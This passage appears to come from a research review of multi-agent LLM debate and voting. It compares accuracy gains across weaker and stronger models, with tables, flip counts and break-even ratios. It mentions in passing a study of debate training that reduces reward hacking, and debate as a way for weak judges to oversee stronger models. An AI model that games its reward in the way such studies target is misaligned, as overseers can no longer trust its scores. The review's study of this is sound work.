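| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |

Running tests on the samples gives information about them that the model didn't have. How useful this information is depends on the tests. On BigCodeBench, right and wrong programs often gave the same results, so even a perfect selection method would have fallen 18.6 points short of coverage. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no right program among the 500 attempts, and no checker could have helped with those. A proof assistant, which verifies each step of a formal proof, is stricter than a set of tests, but it too can only accept a proof if one of the attempts produced it.

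Another model can also raise the limit if it is better at the task. Free checking by gpt-oss-120b closed 71% to 93% of the gap between the small models' votes and their coverage. The improvement came from the stronger model, since results were worse when the model that wrote the samples checked them. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b solved the problems alone, which might have worked better than having it check the small models' samples. They also didn't test a vote among eight samples, but the fourth sample had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have matched the checker.

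New evidence may change a model's most common verdict from wrong to right. A judge that can look up a disputed date, for example, no longer depends on what it learned in training. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues counted search results among the kinds of outside feedback that can make correction work. The improvement in such cases comes from the source, so two copies could benefit only if at least one of them had access to it.

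Training a model on its own majority answers, by contrast, adds no outside information. The model samples each training question many times and learns to give the most common answer. At best, a single sample then does as well as the vote did on those questions, which saves computation. When the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Training might still improve the model's answers to other questions, so the vote's accuracy is not a strict limit there. Liu and colleagues used a different kind of training to improve debate, which required an answer key.

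Judges of open-ended answers usually have no test to run, so the outside information has to come from people. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgements about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's response. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of these judgements and tested it on conversations it had not seen. It predicted people's choices better than eight leading models without such training, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the most consistent of those eight reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two responses swapped places. The small model did better because it had learned these readers' preferences from the human labels.

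## Why gains differ between weaker and stronger models

The 2023 contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is based on three models and 140 questions. Several later studies put weaker and stronger models through the same procedure, which allows a broader test of whether gains generally fall as capability rises.

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these to the 2023 design. They paired two copies of each of ten open models, one at T = 0 and the other at T = 1, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. If the copies' first answers matched, there was no discussion. Otherwise, for up to five rounds, each copy looked for errors in its own answer, criticised the other's, and could revise. A copy that changed its answer had to add a new step of reasoning.

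The paper measures each gain from discussion against a separate score for the model alone, which isn't always a fair baseline. On GSM-Plus, a harder set of 2,400 problems, two copies of Qwen2.5-14B at T = 0 almost never had anything to discuss and never changed an answer between right and wrong. The paper still reports a gain of 4.5 points, which must come from the prompt or the scoring. The score of the two T = 0 copies is a better baseline because it comes from the same program with almost no discussion.

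A second study, *AICCE* (Rahman, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models on a practical task. Copies of each model checked whether packets of internet traffic obeyed the IPv6 standard.

### Gains by starting accuracy

The table lists these results with the earlier ones. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of questions the model initially got wrong, and a negative figure means errors increased. The last column compares discussion with a control that also used several answers. The control is solo revision followed by a vote in *The Cost of Consensus*, the average of separate judges in Chan and colleagues' study, and a vote in the others.

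The rows show how Ferreira and colleagues' 23 models did on common-sense questions, with the models split into three groups by their scores on exam questions. Grouping them by their common-sense scores would exaggerate the weak models' gains, because a model with an unlucky first score looks weak and then seems to improve.

| Study and questions | Model | One answer | Gain in points | Errors removed | Discussion minus control |
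|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, long answers | GPT-3.5 | 61.5% | +6.7 | 17% | no control |
| | Claude | 68.6% | −0.6 | −2% | no control |
| | GPT-4 | 74.3% | +3.6 | 14% | no control |
| Chan and colleagues, open questions | ChatGPT | 53.7% | +6.3 | 14% | +4.5 |
| | GPT-4 | 60.8% | +3.0 | 8% | +2.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | −4.2 | −8% | no control |
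| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.5% | +8.9 | 24% | no control |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0% | +1.3 | 9% | no control |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6% | +0.9 | 10% | no control |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | +0.5 | 7% | no control |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 94.8% | +0.5 | 10% | no control |
| Choi and colleagues, seven sets | Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | +7.3 | 19% | −3.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | +1.7 | 6% | −3.1 |
| *The Cost of Consensus*, GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | +33.2 | 45% | −2.2 |
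| | Qwen2.5-32B | 51.5% | +7.1 | 15% | −4.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, common sense | 6 weakest | 49.0% | +13.0 | 25% | −6.2 |
| | 7 in the middle | 73.4% | +7.3 | 27% | −2.0 |
| | 10 strongest | 86.2% | +0.3 | 2% | −0.1 |
| Wynn and colleagues, three sets | Mistral-7B | – | – | – | −3.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | −3.9 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | – | – | – | +0.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, packets | 5 lowest | 31.6% | +32.9 | 48% | no control |
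| | 7 in the middle | 80.5% | +8.5 | 44% | no control |
| | 4 highest | 92.3% | +2.7 | 36% | no control |

Weaker models usually gained more points over a single answer. Some of the weakest models are exceptions, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did worse in discussion than its T = 0 copy did alone. A temperature of 1 seems to lower scores a lot at that size, as two copies that both ran at T = 1 scored only 39.2% after discussing. The other four models in that study don't fit this pattern neatly either. Mistral-7B started at 20.0% and gained 13.5 points, while two Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-mini, which started between 74% and 87%, changed by less than a point each.

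The share of errors removed is much less regular. It hardly changes from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, though the larger models' figures are imprecise because a gain of half a point is only six or seven problems. It falls steeply from Ferreira and colleagues' middle group to their strongest.

When discussion is compared with a control that also uses several answers, the weaker models' advantage mostly disappears. A weaker model did better with discussion than with the control only in Chan and colleagues' small test. In *The Cost of Consensus*, discussion did worse than the control for both models, though by less for the smaller one. In Ferreira and colleagues' data, nine independent answers raised the weakest group by 19.2 points and debate raised it by 13.0, so the exchange reduced these models' gain by about six points. The strongest group gained almost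 nothing from either method. Much of the weaker models' apparent gain from discussion therefore comes from having more answers.

### Packets that had to pass every check

Rahman and colleagues' study has some of the largest gains for weak models in the table, and its design explains many of them. A program finds the passages of the IPv6 standards that apply to a packet and gives each passage to a separate copy of the model. Each copy decides whether the packet complies with its passage, and the system accepts the packet only if every copy does. In the debate version, copies that are unsure or disagree read one another's reasons and reconsider, for up to five rounds. The test used 1,500 real packets, 300 of which the researchers had altered to break the rules.

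Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 32.2% without debate to 90.3% with it, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 20.8% to 79.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, which started at 93.0%, gained 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that debate mostly benefits models that tend to misjudge at first.

80% of the packets complied, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 80%. Half the models scored less than that without debate. GPT-3.5's score of 20.0% is what a model gets by rejecting every packet, and Mistral 7B's 80.3% is close to what it gets by accepting every one, so neither score is much evidence of how well the model understands the standard. GPT-3.5, the lowest scorer, also gained only 3.1 points from debate.

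Requiring unanimity makes small improvements look large. If ten copies each wrongly object to a sound packet 10% of the time, independently, only 35% of sound packets pass (0.9¹⁰). That rises to 82% if a second look cuts wrongful objections to 2%. A model that objects too readily can therefore gain dozens of percentage points by withdrawing a few objections, and it might withdraw them without reading the other copies' reasons. The study has no control in which the copies reconsidered alone.

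The copies also read different passages, so one could know something that another didn't, which isn't the case for two judges who read the same pair of answers. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model, set off 4,050 debates, compared with 1,059 for GPT-3.5. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that stronger reasoning models needed fewer debates.

### Less headroom and a higher break-even ratio

If stronger models gain fewer points only because they have fewer errors to fix, weaker and stronger models should remove about the same share of their errors. The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit this, as do the results for Qwen models with 3 billion or more parameters.

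A more direct test keeps the model the same and changes how well it can do the task alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes close to this. In its setup, a judge model reads a debate and scores the answer under discussion, and the scores are used to train one of the debaters. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, two turns of debate worked better than one, and three better than two. With the normal judge, a third turn gave no advantage in preliminary runs, because the judge was already performing well. This supports the headroom explanation, but the weakened judge was reading arguments from a more capable model, and a copy with the same weakness would have had less to offer.

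Qwen2.5-32B gained only 0.7 points on the harder GSM-Plus problems from discussion between its T = 0 and T = 1 copies. A lack of room to improve can't explain this, because the model got 27% of those problems wrong, five times its error rate on GSM8K. The copies corrected a much smaller share of the errors on GSM-Plus. On GSM8K, the model got 69 problems wrong at first, and the discussions produced 23 changes from a wrong answer to a right one. On GSM-Plus, it got about 650 wrong, and there were 70 such changes.

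The break-even ratio rises with accuracy, so a stronger model that flipped at the same rates as a weaker one could lose accuracy where the weaker one gained. Srivastava and colleagues' counts show that the rates differ between weaker and stronger models. The next table covers pairs in which both copies ran at the same default temperature.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Corrective flips per harmful flip |
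|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 251 | 156 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 352 | 101 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 115 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |

Across models from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, the copies made about two corrective flips for each harmful one. The 32-billion model had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil, so it had to flip wrong answers at about 18 times the rate of right ones to break even. The 3-billion model needed a ratio of about 6. The actual ratios were about 35 for the larger model and 12 for the smaller one. Both were roughly twice the break-even ratio, so the higher threshold alone doesn't explain the larger model's smaller gain. The larger model also made far fewer flips, 32 compared with 170.

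A ratio of two to one doesn't prove that the copies recognised good arguments. The discussion stops as soon as their answers match, and on problems with many possible answers, the copies are more likely to match if both are right than if both are wrong. Copies that redrew their answers at random until they agreed would therefore also end up right more often than they started. Comparing discussion with random redrawing or solo revision would show how much of the ratio comes from the exchange.

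### Mistakes that every sample repeats

A vote over independent samples can correct only mistakes that vary from sample to sample, so it helps distinguish random mistakes from repeated ones.

In Ferreira and colleagues' control, nine votes removed 38% of the weakest group's errors on common-sense questions, 35% of the middle group's and 3% of the strongest group's. The reductions on the exam questions were similar, at 27%, 37% and 3%, when the models were grouped by their common-sense scores. The strongest models got 14% to 16% of the questions wrong when they answered alone, so they had room to improve, but asking them again hardly helped.

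The weak models probably got some questions wrong because they failed to give a readable answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on exam questions with four options, below the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 49% with debate and 45% with voting. Without this model, the weakest group's gain from voting on common-sense questions falls from 19 to 14 points, still far above the strongest group's 0.4. Some of the strong models' errors may be on questions whose official answer is wrong or open to dispute, and more sampling or discussion would not fix those.

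Shared errors can also explain the GSM-Plus result. Two copies discuss a problem only when their answers differ, so if Qwen2.5-32B gives the same wrong answer at T = 0 and T = 1, the program accepts it without discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* reports a similar outcome on GSM-Hard, where ten copies of the same model ended up almost unanimous but were wrong on about four problems in ten. Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct support, and it is the only one that accounts for the weaker models' large gains from voting.

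Harder questions restore the benefit of discussion for a strong model only if they make the copies disagree. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tested teams on logic puzzles and found that moderate disagreement at the start went with better results, while harder puzzles lowered success for both weak and strong teams.

### Firmer opinions

A model that rarely changes its mind can't gain much from discussion, and Li and colleagues thought that GPT-4 held to its opinions more firmly than GPT-3.5. But firmness reduces the gain only if the model is also firm when it is wrong, since firmness when it is right keeps it from abandoning correct answers. If the wrong copy in a pair switches 60% of the time and the right copy 40%, discussion settles 60% of disputes correctly. If both become half as likely to switch, that falls to 55%. If only the right copy becomes half as likely to switch, it rises to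 70%.

The most recent evidence on firmness comes from Qian, who gave the 50 opinion questions to pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra copies and to committees made up of three copies, different GPT-5.6 models, or models from different companies. Across these arrangements, members ended with the option they first chose in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

An argument could still affect a model without changing which option it chose. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier position fell from agreeing completely to agreeing mostly in 46 of 55 cases. The probability it gave to its chosen option barely changed. Inkling, the other open model Qian examined this way, rarely lowered its rating.

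Qian did not measure accuracy, since opinion questions have no right answers. Keeping most answers unchanged could be good or bad for a judge, depending on which answers it kept. The study also included no weaker or older models, so it can't show that firmness increases with capability. On factual questions, Soffer and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to conformity unless the models could reason first.

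Srivastava and colleagues' pairs give a rough check, using problems with right answers. With both copies at the default temperature, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed between right and wrong about four times per ten rounds of discussion, and Qwen2.5-32B about five times. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which are probably more common in the small model. Even so, the large copies don't seem to have resisted each other once they disagreed, though they disagreed much less often than the small ones.

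### Models that check their own work

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and often recheck their steps. If this catches the errors a critic would catch, discussion should help these models little. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning made the extra turns useful, which fits this explanation and the headroom explanation equally well.

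Other results don't fit this pattern. Ferreira and colleagues tested two models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With debate, the 14-billion-parameter version gained 7 points on exam questions and 8 on common sense, and the 32-billion-parameter version gained 8 and 4. Other models with similar starting scores gained about as much. The vote matched or beat debate in all four cases, by up to six points. Evidently, these two models still made mistakes that varied between samples, despite their long reasoning.

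In the packet study, o1 scored 95.7% without debate and 99.8% with it. Debate removed nearly all its errors, a larger share than for any other model. A reasoning model can therefore still benefit from debate, at least when its copies read different passages. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model's remaining mistakes are random, which reasoning at length doesn't determine.

### The case that stronger models gain more

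There is a serious argument that stronger models should gain more from discussion, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. To benefit from a discussion, a model has to follow an argument, check it and distinguish it from a plausible bad one. These skills are difficult, and a weak model may lack them. A strong model that sees its copy's reasoning may notice where its own went wrong, even if it would never have found the mistake unprompted. On this view, discussion relies on an ability to verify arguments that improves as models get stronger, and weak models mostly gain from it by accident.

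The best evidence for this comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems that a program could check. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from only one model. Debate helped significantly in the three most capable of five pairings of debaters and judge. In the other two, the judges checked far fewer claims when they had a critique to read, and seemed to summarise it instead of testing it. A single independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

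Pecher found a similar trend when four different models debated 50 questions. Groups of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally got worse, and those with models of about 30 billion improved a little. The group with the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had the biggest improvements, and some of its members scored close to 100%. Others in that group declined, mostly because they wrote too much and broke the answer format.

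Equal-budget comparisons also offer some support. On exam questions, the eleven strongest of Ferreira and colleagues' models scored 85.7% with debate and 84.5% with the vote, while the seven weakest scored 59.4% and 61.3%. Among their teams of three different models, debate was significantly better than a vote only when all three members were strong, and the difference was 0.44 points. On a set of school science questions, Srivastava and colleagues report that debate raised Qwen2.5-7B from 87.2% to 91.6% and Qwen2.5-14B from 90.3% to 93.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 69.2% to 68.5%. The science figures use the separate baseline that exaggerated gains on GSM-Plus, so the larger models' improvement may be partly an artefact.

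This is reasonable evidence that stronger models make better use of other models' arguments, but weaker evidence about copies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a copy of the judge is exactly as good as the judge. Pecher's groups contained different models, and when identical copies debated, none of the three sizes improved. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that teams with higher initial accuracy do better, but such teams would finish ahead even if the debate added nothing.

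Stronger models tend to disagree less often, so they have to be better at recognising good arguments to gain as much from discussion. If a weak pair of judges disagrees on 30% of questions and settles 60% of those disputes correctly, it gains 3 percentage points over its members' average accuracy. A strong pair that disagrees on only 6% would have to settle every dispute correctly to gain as much. Srivastava and colleagues' pairs of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.04 rounds of discussion per GSM8K problem, so they disagreed on at most about 4% of the problems.

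A fairer comparison would give the stronger model harder questions, so that both models start with the same accuracy. The closest match in Srivastava and colleagues' results is three models that started between 72% and 75%. Llama with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, lost 0.5 points in discussion between a T = 0 and a T = 1 copy. On the harder GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.8 points and Qwen2.5-32B gained 0.7. Qwen2.5-32B has about ten times as many parameters as the Llama model, but with about the same share of questions left to correct, it did at most slightly better.
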